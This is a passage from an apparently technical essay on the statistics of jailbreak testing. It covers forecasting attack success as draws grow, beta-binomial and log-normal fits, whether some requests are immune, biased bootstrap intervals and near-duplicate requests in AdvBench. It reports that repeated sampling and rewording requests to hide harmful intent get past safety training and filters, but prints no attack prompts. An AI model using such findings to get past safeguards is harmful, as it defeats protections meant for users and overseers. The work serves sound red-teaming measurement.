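| --- | --- | --- |
| Two draws: both succeed | 12 | 12 |
| Two draws: one succeeds | 16 | 16 |
| Two draws: neither succeeds | 72 | 72 |
| Three draws: exactly two succeed | 14 | 2 |
| Broken within 100 draws | 33 | practically all |

The first set has a group that never succeeds, and the second has a group that always does. A beta-binomial fit to two draws per request would return model C for either set, with an ASR@100 of 66%. A third draw per request separates them easily.

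The general rule comes from counting unknowns. A mixture of r groups has r success rates and r − 1 free shares (the last share is whatever is left over), which makes 2r − 1 unknowns. With n draws per request, the count can take n + 1 values whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply n independent numbers. The tester therefore needs

n ≥ 2r − 1,

or three draws for two groups, five for three groups and seven for four. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, was among the first to prove results of this kind for binomial mixtures. Blischke proved in 1964 that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, according to *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015).

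The same condition applies to language-model judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats a model's repeated verdicts as draws from two hidden groups, items whose true label is yes and items whose true label is no. Separating the groups requires at least three verdicts per item and the assumption that the judge's two error rates sum to less than 1. Without that assumption, the "yes" and "no" labels could be swapped without changing the data.

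Meeting the condition guarantees a unique answer only when the number of requests is unlimited. With 100 requests, two groups at θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.10 would be nearly impossible to tell apart after three draws per request. The rule also requires the tester to know the number of groups in advance, and a smooth curve such as a Beta distribution is equivalent to infinitely many groups.

### More requests or more draws

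A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between drawing many times on a few requests and a few times on many. For estimating the distribution of θ, adding requests usually helps more. The variance of the fitted α falls in inverse proportion to the number of requests, while extra draws on the same requests reduce it less and less, because they only make the estimate of each request's θ more precise and don't add requests to the sample.

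Feng and colleagues worked out how best to divide 10,000 draws among requests when the true distribution is Beta(0.4, 4). The estimate of α was most precise with about 10 draws on each of 1,000 requests, and the estimate of β with about 5 draws on each of 2,000. In a separate simulation with 159 requests, the estimates from 50 draws per request were nearly as good as those from 1,000.

They also compared splits on the real jailbreak data. The average forecasting errors, in percentage points, were:

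| Total draws | 40 requests | 80 requests | 159 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 8,000 | 2.27 | 2.19 | 2.15 |
| About 800 | 3.46 | 2.98 | 3.42 |

The paper labels these budgets 80,000 and 8,000, but 40 requests with 200 draws each, an example from the larger budget, total only 8,000. With the larger budget, how the draws are divided among requests hardly matters. With the smaller one, 80 requests with 10 draws each do better than 159 with 5. Ten times as many draws cut the error by only about a third.

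This advice is for forecasting an average and is poor for finding out which requests are safe. After ten draws without a success, a request's θ could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so a test that is excellent for estimating α can be nearly useless for showing that any particular request is safe.

### Spending the draws on the hardest requests

The number of draws doesn't have to be the same for every request. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted the same beta-binomial likelihood three months before SABER appeared and combined it with an adaptive way of choosing the next draw. (Pass@k is the name for ASR@N in work on mathematics and programming, where success is a good thing.)

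Kazdan and colleagues also compare their method with stronger alternatives than the naive estimate. The most common one draws a straight line through the measured success rates on logarithmic axes and extends it. They list several faults in this method. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally precise, but they all come from the same draws, and some are much more precise than others. The power law may also not yet hold at the small N that is practical for the tester. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

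The other competing estimator, used by Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed proportions into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. It puts too much weight near zero and so underestimates success at large N. Schaeffer and colleagues also added a third parameter to cap θ, because on most of their data no request had a success rate near 1. Kazdan and colleagues found that the cap did not improve predictions.

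In one simulation, 64 problems had success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecasters had 256 draws in total to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. With four draws per problem, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. This test favors the beta-binomial because an even spread is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. But the beta-binomial forecasts were also the closest on real data, including the jailbreak results of Hughes and colleagues.

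The adaptive rule gives each new draw to the request with the fewest successes so far, and among those to the one with the fewest draws. The reasoning is that a request with θ = 0.25 and one with θ = 0.75 are both certain to fall within 1,000 attempts, so there is no point in finding out which is which. Kazdan and colleagues derive the ideal allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming that the tester somehow knows every θ in advance and makes many draws. The number of draws on a request should then be proportional to

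√(θ(1 − θ)^(2N−1)).

This is largest at θ = 1/(2N). For a forecast of ASR@1000, a request with θ = 0.0005 should get about 29 times as many draws as one with θ = 0.005. A request with θ = 0 should get none, but a tester can't tell it apart from one with θ = 0.0005 without making the draws. The fit remains valid under the adaptive rule because the choice of the next request depends only on results already seen.

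The rule works best when most requests are easy and a few are very hard. When most requests are hard, as in tests of a well-defended model, there are few easy requests to take draws from, so the rule spreads draws almost evenly. Kazdan and colleagues say that on their real data they could not separate the benefit of the rule from that of the better fit. Another problem for jailbreak tests is that the rule sends most draws to requests with no successes, where the judge's false alarms do the most harm.

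One of their simulations resembles model B. Half of 100 problems had θ = 0.3 and the other half had θ = 0, so the true success rate within 1,000 attempts was 50%. With equal numbers of draws per problem, the fit overestimated that rate and improved only slowly as the number of draws grew. A Beta distribution gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly 0, so the fit treated the 50 impossible problems as merely difficult and predicted that some would eventually be solved. With the adaptive rule, the impossible problems soon accumulated enough failures to bring the forecast close to 50%.

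## When one Beta distribution fails: separate groups and unresolved requests

The obvious way to handle impossible cases like these is to put them in a separate group. Feng and colleagues sketch this as an extension of SABER. A share p₀ of the requests has θ = 0 exactly (a point mass at zero), and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The scaling formula becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − p₀) × (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)),

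so ASR@N levels off at 1 − p₀ however long the attacker keeps trying. They suggest hard refusals, safety filters and restrictions on the model's output as possible causes.

The opposing view is that no such group exists, and that requests with no successes are at the far end of a continuum. Both views can fit the same test results equally well. They differ on whether an attacker who kept sampling after the test would gradually break the remaining requests.

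### A point mass that missed its own data

Zhang and colleagues tried the point mass on their tests of SAGE, the defense that tells the target to check each request before answering. Each of the 100 requests had one fixed prompt and 100 draws, so θ here belongs to an exact prompt. The fit came out too low even at 100 draws, where the answer was already known:

| Requests broken | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
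| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured, 100 draws | 67% | 22% | 15% |
| Point mass plus Beta, 100 draws | 55.3% | 18.9% | 9.3% |
| Point mass plus Beta, 1,000 draws | 64.5% | 21.5% | 14.4% |

The success rates forecast for 1,000 draws are lower than those already measured at 100. This is impossible, because a request that succeeds within the first 100 draws still counts as a success at 1,000. Zhang and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions beyond 100 draws. They attribute the problem to the shape of the data, which they call bimodal, with some requests that succeed on nearly every draw and a long tail of requests that rarely succeed.

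Their other published figures don't fit that description. On Llama, 469 successes were spread over 67 requests, with a median of 4 each, and ten draws per request would have broken 27.9% of the test set. If two requests had succeeded on 90 draws each, the other 65 would have had 289 successes between them. Even with those spread as evenly as possible, ten draws would have broken less than 27%, so at most one request on Llama can have succeeded that often. By the same reasoning, no request on Qwen can have. On Gemma there were only 22 successes across 15 requests, so no request can have had more than 8.

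The fitting method is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used the method of moments, which chooses parameters that give the curve the same mean and variance as the data. Judging by the published forecasts, they also seem to have set p₀ to the share of requests with no success in 100 draws, which is 33% for Llama. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.70 and 9.3 for the other 67% has the right mean and reproduces both Llama forecasts.

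If so, the fit could not have succeeded on any data. It puts every unbroken request in the immune group, which caps the predicted ASR@N at the measured 67%. But under the Beta distribution, some requests outside that group would also go 100 draws without a success, so the predicted ASR@100 must be below 67%.

A single Beta distribution with no point mass does much better. Its two parameters can be chosen to match the measured rates at 1 and 100 draws, which leaves the rate at 10 draws as a check:

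| Requests broken | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (α, β) | 0.44, 8.9 | 0.075, 4.2 | 0.28, 127 |
| Single Beta, 10 draws | 28.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Measured, 10 draws | 27.9% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Single Beta, 1,000 draws | 88% | 34% | 46% |

The check comes within a point on all three models. These are only summary figures, though, and a match at three numbers of draws doesn't prove that the individual success rates follow a Beta distribution. The Gemma forecast also rests on only 22 successes. But the failed fit isn't evidence for two peaks or against SABER, which fits by maximum likelihood and has no point mass.

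### A mixture with three parts

A fairer test would let the data decide how large the immune group is, and would also allow for a group that nearly always succeeds. Let p₀ be the share of requests with θ = 0, p₁ the share with a high success rate h, and p_B the share that follows a Beta distribution. The three shares add up to 1. The probability of k successes in n draws on a request is then

L(k) = p₀ × [1 if k = 0, otherwise 0] + p₁ × (n choose k) × h^k × (1 − h)^(n−k) + p_B × BB(k),

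where BB(k) is the beta-binomial probability from the previous section. The likelihood of the whole test is the product of L(k) over all requests.

The usual way to maximise it is expectation-maximisation. If the tester knew which group each request belonged to, estimating the parameters would be easy, and if the tester knew the parameters, it would be easy to say which group each request probably belonged to. The method starts from a guess and alternates:

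1. For each request, divide each of the three terms in L(k) by their sum. This gives the probability that the request belongs to each group.
2. Set each share to the average of those probabilities. Set h to the successes divided by the draws, weighting each request by its probability of belonging to the high group. Refit α and β by maximum likelihood with the weights for the Beta group.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the process can stop at a local maximum, so it is worth running from several starting points.

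Here are invented counts for 100 requests with ten draws each:

| Successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 54 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The calculation starts with equal shares, h = 0.95 and a flat Beta distribution (α = β = 1), which gives every count from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11. For a request with no successes, the immune group's term is 1/3 and the Beta group's is 1/33, so the request has a 92% probability of being immune. A request with ten successes has an 87% probability of belonging to the high group. After one round, the shares are about 50% immune, 9% high and 41% Beta.

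The Beta curve then shifts toward low success rates, because most of the requests assigned to it succeeded only a few times. The probability that a request in the Beta group has no successes rises from 9% to 29%, so the fit assigns more of the requests with no successes to that group. The shares settle at about 40% immune, 10% high and 50% Beta, with α near 0.96, β near 3.7 and h at 1. Of the 54 requests with no successes, the fit attributes 40 to immunity and 14 to chance.

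That looks like a discovery of 40 immune requests, but the same counts can be fitted with no immune group at all. With p₀ fixed at zero, the Beta part covers 90 requests and its parameters become 0.29 and 2.3:

| | Observed | With an immune group | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No successes | 54 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 1 success | 11 | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 2 successes | 8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 3 successes | 6 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
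| 4 to 9 successes | 11 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 successes | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Forecast: broken within 100 draws | | 58 | 71 |
| Forecast: broken within 1,000 draws | | 60 | 85 |

Adding the immune group makes the data only about twice as probable, which is negligible support for an extra parameter, but the forecasts for 1,000 draws differ by 25 requests. The counting rule from the previous section would not have caught this problem, because the mixture has five unknowns and ten draws give ten independent numbers. p₀ is hard to estimate because nearly all the information about it comes from the balance between zeros and very low counts, and a Beta curve with a small α can produce almost any balance.

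Extra information about each request can help. *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling* (2021) fits a similar model, in which zeros come from either a separate process or the Beta part, and adds a variable that predicts both. In simulations, the model distinguished the two kinds of zero much better than random guessing, although the researchers had centred one of its priors on the true value. In a jailbreak test, a log showing that a filter had blocked every attempt on a request would help in the same way.

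### What zero successes in 100 draws leaves open

A request is unresolved if none of its draws succeeded. After 100 draws without a success, the upper limit on θ is about 3%, the value at which (1 − θ)^100 falls to 5%. For n draws, the limit is approximately 3/n. A request with θ at the 3% limit would be practically certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Unresolved requests can't all be at the 3% limit, because 95% of requests with that θ would have succeeded at least once in 100 draws. But lower rates are dangerous too. A request with θ = 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 draws and a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000.

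In the SABER experiments, Feng and colleagues tested twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. On average, about 20% of requests were unbroken after 100 draws and 8% after 1,000, so about 60% of the requests still unbroken after 100 draws had broken by 1,000. That share was about a third for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini and nearly 100% for Jailbreak-R1 on the same model with the HarmBench judge. Each draw used a new prompt, so θ in these tests describes a request.

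A tester who reported that requests with no successes in 100 draws "never" succeed would have been wrong about most of them. The experiments don't show whether the remaining 8% would have produced a success within 10,000 draws.

### A continuum with no immune requests

Biroli ran the attack that far and proposes a model in which every request has a θ above zero. It borrows from the physics of particles escaping over a barrier, where the chance of escape falls exponentially with the barrier's height. For one altered version of a request,

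success rate = e^(−a − v/T),

where T is the temperature, a is a fixed barrier belonging to the request, and v is an additional barrier that differs from version to version. The values of v follow an exponential distribution, so most versions have a low additional barrier and a few have a very high one. Some requests have higher additional barriers on average than others. Five numbers describe the whole test set: the mean and spread of the fixed barriers, the mean and spread of the parameter that controls the additional ones, and the correlation between the two.

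If the attacker makes only one draw per version, the five numbers reduce to two. Averaging over versions gives each request's success rate θ, and E = −ln θ is its effective barrier. Biroli found that E follows a bell curve across requests, which makes θ log-normal. The mean and standard deviation of E are 3.07 and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 4.40 and 1.76 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

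After N draws, the unbroken share is approximately the average of e^(−Nθ) over this log-normal distribution. The share doesn't follow a power law in N, because a log-normal curve thins out near θ = 0 faster than any power of θ, whereas a Beta curve with α below 1 piles up requests there. The exponent of the decline therefore keeps rising as N grows, roughly in proportion to log N.

Biroli measured this on the 7-billion-parameter model, using the range where no single request made up more than half of what was left. The exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 draws to 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many draws would leave 47% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, compared with only 13% at 0.89. Under a stricter judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65, close to the model's prediction. A rising exponent would also explain why nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low.

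### The 10,000-draw test

For the main test, Biroli fitted the model to the run with 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the separate run with 10,000. The table gives the average error in predicting the unbroken share between 100 and 10,000 draws, on a log10 scale:

| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 |
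| Qwen 3B, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 7B, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.09 means the predicted share was off by a factor of about 1.2. Errors of 0.22 and 0.29 mean it was off by factors of 1.7 and nearly 2. The log-normal has the lowest error in every row. It also predicted more accurately than the Beta when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and predicted the other half.

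The fit used 30,000 responses per request, though, more than the 10,000 draws it was predicting. The result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve but provides little evidence about forecasting from a small test, which is what SABER is for. Biroli also tested only random noise added to the text or its numerical representation, on small open-weight models.

The check that E follows a bell curve uses a separate fit for each request, which needs at least three successes. When Granite alone judged, every request on the 3-billion-parameter model had enough successes, but when both judges had to agree, 98 of the 400 didn't. The bell curve is therefore observed for requests that break but only assumed for those that hardly ever do, which are the requests in dispute.

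Still, the assumption passes a simple test. The fitted bell curves contain no immune requests, yet they predict that about 45 requests on the smaller model and 47 on the larger would remain unbroken after 10,000 draws when both judges had to agree. The observed counts were 39 (about 10% of requests) and 43, so a continuous distribution accounts for all the apparent immunity without a point mass.

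A second test set, of 200 HarmBench requests, was less informative because so few requests had been broken that every forecasting method was nearly right. Under the HarmBench judge, 86 had no success in 1,950 draws, and 135 had none when both judges had to agree. Under Granite, the average barrier differed between HarmBench's six subject categories. Biroli calls the result a mild mixture. The standard deviation of E was 0.77 overall and 0.66 within categories, so the groups exist but overlap heavily.

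### Where the exponential phase comes from

At large N the unbroken share sometimes stops following anything like a power law and starts to fall exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attribute this to the strength of the attack. They sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly, with and without adversarial text added to the request. Without the addition, or with a weak one, the unbroken share followed a power law. Strong additions produced

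unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

Their theorem explains both cases using the smallest success rate in the population, θ_min. Every request fails N times in a row with probability at most (1 − θ_min)^N. Factoring this bound out of the average gives the exponential, with μ = −ln(1 − θ_min). The remaining average depends on how many requests have success rates just above θ_min, and gives the power law. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, θ_min is zero, so the exponential factor equals 1 and only the power law remains.

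In this account, a strong attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of success, so no group is immune. The curve for the small Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

Biroli argues that the phase is only what any finite test set without immune requests must eventually reach, once its hardest request dominates what is left of the average. The changeover comes at about 1/θ draws, where θ is the hardest request's success rate. In the Granite results for the smaller Qwen model, 1/θ was 111 draws, and the curve left the predicted path at around that point. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests, larger subsets followed the predicted path for longer.

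That last result helps distinguish the two explanations. If a real minimum exists, the exponential phase should start at about the same N however many requests the test set has, whereas if the test set is too small, adding requests should make the phase start at a larger N. Biroli's data favour the second explanation for a mild attack. They don't refute Halder and colleagues, who see the exponential phase only under strong attacks. But a strong attack also raises the success rate of the hardest request, so a limited test set would show a false exponential phase at a smaller N too. Comparing strong and weak attacks on the same requests therefore can't show which explanation is right.

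Judge errors can also create a minimum, because the observed success rate can't fall below the judge's false alarm rate. Granite's false alarms set that minimum at about 1.4% on the 20 hardest requests, so the exponential phase in those results probably reflects the judge's errors more than the model's behavior.

### Two opposite mistakes with unresolved requests

Setting θ to zero for unresolved requests makes the model look safer than the data justify, which is apparently what happened in the failed fit by Zhang and colleagues. Dropping those requests makes it look less safe than the data justify.

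Biroli shows how large that effect can be. An earlier version of the analysis averaged the separate fits and so left out every request with fewer than three successes. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 20 of 100 requests and gave a mean barrier of 2.05, compared with 2.75 when all 100 were included. Including them all lowers a typical request's θ from 13% to 6%, so leaving out the hard requests had made the model look twice as easy to break.

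The remedy is to fit the counts of all requests, as the beta-binomial method does. An unresolved request then counts as evidence that θ is low, without setting θ to a specific value. Statisticians call such observations censored. The term comes from survival analysis, where patients still alive when a trial ends stay in the calculation.

Whether to include unresolved requests mattered as much as the choice of curve. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen with both judges required to agree, the log-normal's error in the 10,000-draw test was 0.02 with those requests and 0.22 without them. The Beta fit, which included them all, had an error of 0.15, so it was more accurate than the log-normal fitted without them.

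### An interval that almost never contains the truth

Unresolved requests are also a problem for the bootstrap, a common way to put an interval around a result by resampling the data. Zhang and colleagues first picked 100 requests at random with replacement, then redrew each one's successes as if its observed success rate were its true θ.

A request with no successes has none in any resample, but a request with one success in 100 draws has none in about 37% of resamples. Requests can therefore drop out of the broken group but never join it, so the share of broken requests is too low in nearly every resample.

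They measured the error in a simulation of 100 requests, each with θ = 1% and 100 draws. The true share broken within 100 draws is 63.4%, but the intended 95% interval contained that value in only 4% of simulated datasets. Redrawing lowers the expected share to about 47%, so a typical interval runs from roughly 37% to 57%, below the true value.

The bias shows in the real results, where the measured value is near the top of its interval. On Llama it is 67%, with an interval of 51% to 70%, and on Gemma it is 15%, with an interval of 5% to 17%. When an attack had no successes, the interval shrank to zero. Zhang and colleagues use the lower ends of the intervals only as cautious minimums, and for attacks with few or no successes they quote exact binomial limits instead. For 0 broken requests out of 100, the exact upper limit is 3.6%.

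The second stage is unnecessary when the interval is for the share of requests broken within the number of draws actually made. Each request either broke or didn't, and that outcome already reflects the random variation in its draws. If the requests are independent, resampling whole requests or using the ordinary binomial interval is enough. For Llama, that gives about 57% to 76%. An interval for a larger number of draws requires a model for the unresolved requests and depends on that model's assumptions about them.

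### What more draws would show

ASR@N should level off below 100% if an immune group exists, and keep rising if success rates form a continuum. The best requests to test this on are those that have already survived the longest, such as the 39 that Biroli could not break in 10,000 draws on the smaller Qwen model when both judges had to agree.

If each of these 39 requests got another 90,000 draws, the fitted log-normal implies that only about 2 would remain unbroken. A continuum with a Beta-shaped tail and an α of 0.3 would leave about 20. If most of the requests are immune, most would remain unbroken. This test would take about 3.5 million responses, slightly fewer than the 4 million in the run that produced the 39. A slow decline would be hard to interpret, because a Beta tail with a very small α looks much like a plateau over any range that is practical to test.

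The rise must also come from real successes. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes they got by repeating unchanged requests reflect a small true success rate or are artifacts of sampling, such as incoherent responses that the judge counts as successes. Their informal reading of the responses suggests that small true rates play a part. Over 100,000 draws, even a judge that wrongly flags one response in 100,000 would make most immune requests look broken, so someone would have to read every flagged response.

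A point mass is much more plausible for exact prompts, because Llama Guard 3 blocked 86 of 100 fixed prompts on every draw. A plateau there is real as long as the attacker keeps the same wording. Biroli's continuum concerns requests whose wording changes on every draw, so the same test set can have a large immune group when the wording is fixed and none when it changes.

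## When prompts are not independent

Every fit in the last two sections multiplies the probabilities of the counts for different requests. This is valid only if draws on the same request are independent once its success rate θ is fixed, and the requests are independent samples from one population.

Draws are not independent when a hundred of them amount to one attempt, as in the temperature-0 runs of Zhang and colleagues, or when an attack adapts as it runs. Some of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared run in streams, where each revision of a prompt builds on earlier attempts, so the tenth attempt can have a very different chance of success from the first. The formula 1 − (1 − θ)^N doesn't describe such a search. A tester can instead treat the whole search as one draw, restart it from scratch several times and record how many searches succeed.

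Requests can depend on each other in several ways, and extra draws on the same requests don't help with any of them.

### How requests come to succeed or fail together

The simplest cause is repetition in the test set. Many of the requests in the experiments above came from AdvBench, which contains 520. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) converted each request into a vector representing its meaning and compared all pairs. More than 45% of the requests had a near-identical match (a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical). At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics questions. Keeping one request from each group of similar requests at a threshold of 0.9 left 207 of the 520. HarmBench has much less repetition. In its standard set of 200 requests, 16% had a match at 0.85, and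 the same filtering at 0.9 left all 200.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 AdvBench requests are slight variations of one request about building a bomb. The repetition probably comes from how researchers made the dataset. They wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to a language model and asked for ten more, according to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

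Testing a smaller sample doesn't remove the problem. About 70% of random samples of 50 AdvBench requests would include at least two of the 24 bomb requests. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by using a set of 50 from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates.

A shared attack template also makes results dependent, because any change to the template affects every request. When Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in their fixed prompts, which all used one template, the number of requests with harmful output in one condition fell from 67 to 61 in one rerun and to 59 in another. Chance could explain a drop of that size, but testing more requests with the same template would not have averaged out the error.

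Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a prefix added before all 159 requests. This raised the final success rate for text by about 12 points on GPT-4o, 20 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the sample contains only one prefix per model, these figures are good evidence about the prefixes used but weak evidence about how well another prefix from the same search would work.

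Some searches reuse what worked on one request when they attack the next. If a search finds a successful wording on the tenth request and reuses it on the remaining 90, all 90 outcomes depend on one chance discovery. Starting with a different request could give a very different total number of successes. The independent unit is then the whole run through the test set, and the tester needs several fresh runs to see how much the total varies.

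Test sets can also consist of requests that earlier models failed. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists a focus on harder examples among the reasons researchers test only part of a dataset, often without documenting how they chose it. Suppose an old and a new model both have an ASR@1 of 20%, with success rates spread as in model C and a correlation of 0.7 between the two models' rates. A tester makes one draw per request on the old model and keeps the requests that succeeded. The selection formula for resent prompts gives the old model an expected score of 0.2 + 0.08/0.2, or 60%, on fresh draws from this set, and the new model 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.08/0.2, or 48%. The new model would seem a clear improvement on the old model's recorded 100%, and even on its 60%, although both have the same ASR@1 over the full pool.

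Even an independent sample represents only the population it came from. Golchin and Wetter had a model rewrite requests to remove overtly alarming words while keeping the harmful intent. Across ten target models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on the 207 AdvBench requests and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. An error bar around the 3.9% accounts for chance in which AdvBench-style requests the tester used, but not for the effect of rewording them.

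### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

For draws on requests, the intraclass correlation ρ was the share of the variance that comes from differences between requests. More generally, ρ is the share that comes from differences between groups, and it is also the correlation between two outcomes from the same group. A group can be the draws on one request or the requests in one family of near-duplicates.

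Take a group of m outcomes, each with variance v. Their sum has m variances of v plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρv, for a total of mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the outcomes were independent, the total would be mv. The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative about the average.

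The filter experiment is an extreme case. With fixed prompts, 10 requests passed on all 100 draws, 86 on none, and 4 on 315 of their 400 draws. The overall rate was 13.15%, so the total variance is 0.1315 × 0.8685 = 0.114. Only the four requests in between have any variance within them. If they all had the same rate of about 0.79, each would have a variance of 0.167, which averages to 0.0067 over the 100 requests. That is 6% of the total, so ρ is about 0.94. (If the four rates differed, ρ would be slightly higher.)

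The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.94, or about 94, so the 10,000 draws carry as much information as about 106 independent ones. The standard error of the pass rate is 3.3 percentage points, whereas treating all draws as independent gives 0.34 points.

The standard error of 3.3 points, rather than 0.34, applies to a claim about requests in general. For a claim about only these 100 prompts, 0.34 is also wrong. The standard error is then about 0.08 points, because only the randomness within the four unsettled requests matters.

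Near-duplicate requests have the same effect even with one draw per request. Suppose 100 requests form 20 families of five, the attacks in each family either all succeed or all fail, and the average success rate is 20%. Then ρ = 1, the design effect is 5, and the test has only 20 independent results. The standard error is √(0.16/20), or 8.9 points, compared with 4 points for 100 unrelated requests. With ρ = 0.5, it would be 6.9 points.

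Families differ in size, and large ones reduce the effective number of requests the most. If members of a family always share an outcome, the effective number is n² divided by the sum of the squared family sizes. For AdvBench, this would be 207 if all the families that Golchin and Wetter found were the same size. If one family contains the 24 bomb requests, the effective number is at most about 153.

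Those figures are worst cases, because Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the texts are, not how often they share an outcome. Many requests that did not get past Llama Guard 3 with a fixed prompt did after small changes in wording, so ρ within a family could be well below 1. It could also differ between models.

In a typical calculation that assumes independence, Beyer and colleagues get a 95% interval of 42% to 58% from 75 successes on 150 requests. They warn that the real uncertainty is probably much higher. A design effect of 2.5 would widen the interval to about 37% to 63%.

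### What families do to a mixture fit

A mixture fit identifies groups of requests with similar success rates, and a family of paraphrases is such a group. Suppose a test set has 85 unrelated requests with low success rates and 15 paraphrases of one request, each with θ near 0.6. With enough draws, the three-part mixture from the previous section would find a high group with a share of 15%. This describes the test set accurately, but the high group exists only because the test set contains 15 versions of the same request.

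The interval around that share would also be far too narrow. For 15 unrelated requests out of 100, the 95% interval is about 9% to 24%, but resampling whole families widens it to roughly 0% to 35%. In 37% of those resamples, the family is missing and the peak disappears.

Duplicates also distort the choice between statistical models. In the invented counts from the previous section, adding an immune group made the data only about twice as probable. If the test set contained five copies of every request, all with the same counts, the factor would be 2^5, or 32. The usual test statistic, twice the natural logarithm of that factor, would rise from 1.4 to 6.9 and pass the 5% threshold of 3.84. The tester would then report an immune group even though the copies added no new information.

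Biroli's error bars may be too small, because the fits use the first 400 AdvBench requests and the error bars come from resampling single requests, which treats them as independent. For the two Qwen instruct models, the average barriers are 3.07 ± 0.03 and 4.40 ± 0.10. If those 400 requests are as repetitive as the whole set and near-duplicates share their barriers, the errors should be at least 1.6 times as large. Errors 1.6 times as large would still be much smaller than the difference between the two models.

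Biroli split the requests for the held-out test at random, which put many near-duplicates on opposite sides, so the "unseen" half partly repeats the fitted one. Under the stricter judges, the log-normal's errors were 0.02 to 0.07 on a log10 scale, and the Beta's were 0.11 to 0.21. The overlap between halves helped both curves equally, so the log-normal probably still predicts better, but both sets of errors are likely too small. Splitting the requests by family would fix this.

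The SABER fits used HarmBench requests, so near-duplicates should matter less there.

### Clustered errors and resampled families

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for any pattern of dependence within a family but assume that families are independent of each other. Take each request's score minus the overall average, add up these deviations within each family, and square the total. Then

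SE² = (sum of the squared family totals) / n²,

where n is the number of requests. In the example with 20 families, each of the four successful families has a total of 5 × 0.8 = 4, and each of the 16 others has a total of 5 × (−0.2) = −1. The squares add up to 4 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 80, so the standard error is √(80/10,000), or 8.9 points, as before. The calculation needs no estimate of ρ and only one draw per request.

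Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from the other figures with the design effect formula, as if all groups in a benchmark were equally large:

| Benchmark | Questions per group | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP, questions on the same passage | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
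| MGSM, translations of the same question | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H, questions on the same passage | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

MGSM is the closest to a family of reworded requests, and its ρ is far from 1. Even so, the clustered error is nearly twice the ordinary one. (*evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but it comes from DROP's shared passages.)

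If each request has several draws, the tester should average them first and then cluster by family.

For a quantity without a simple formula, such as the parameters of a mixture, the tester can resample whole families. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The cluster bootstrap picks families at random with replacement and keeps every prompt in them. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples within each family, which usually gives wider intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the hierarchical version for AI agents that operate computers, because resampling only individual runs ignores that some tasks are harder than others.

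The cluster bootstrap is safer for ASR@N because it keeps each request's draws intact. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, redrawing outcomes within requests caused the bias, and the interval almost never contained the true value.

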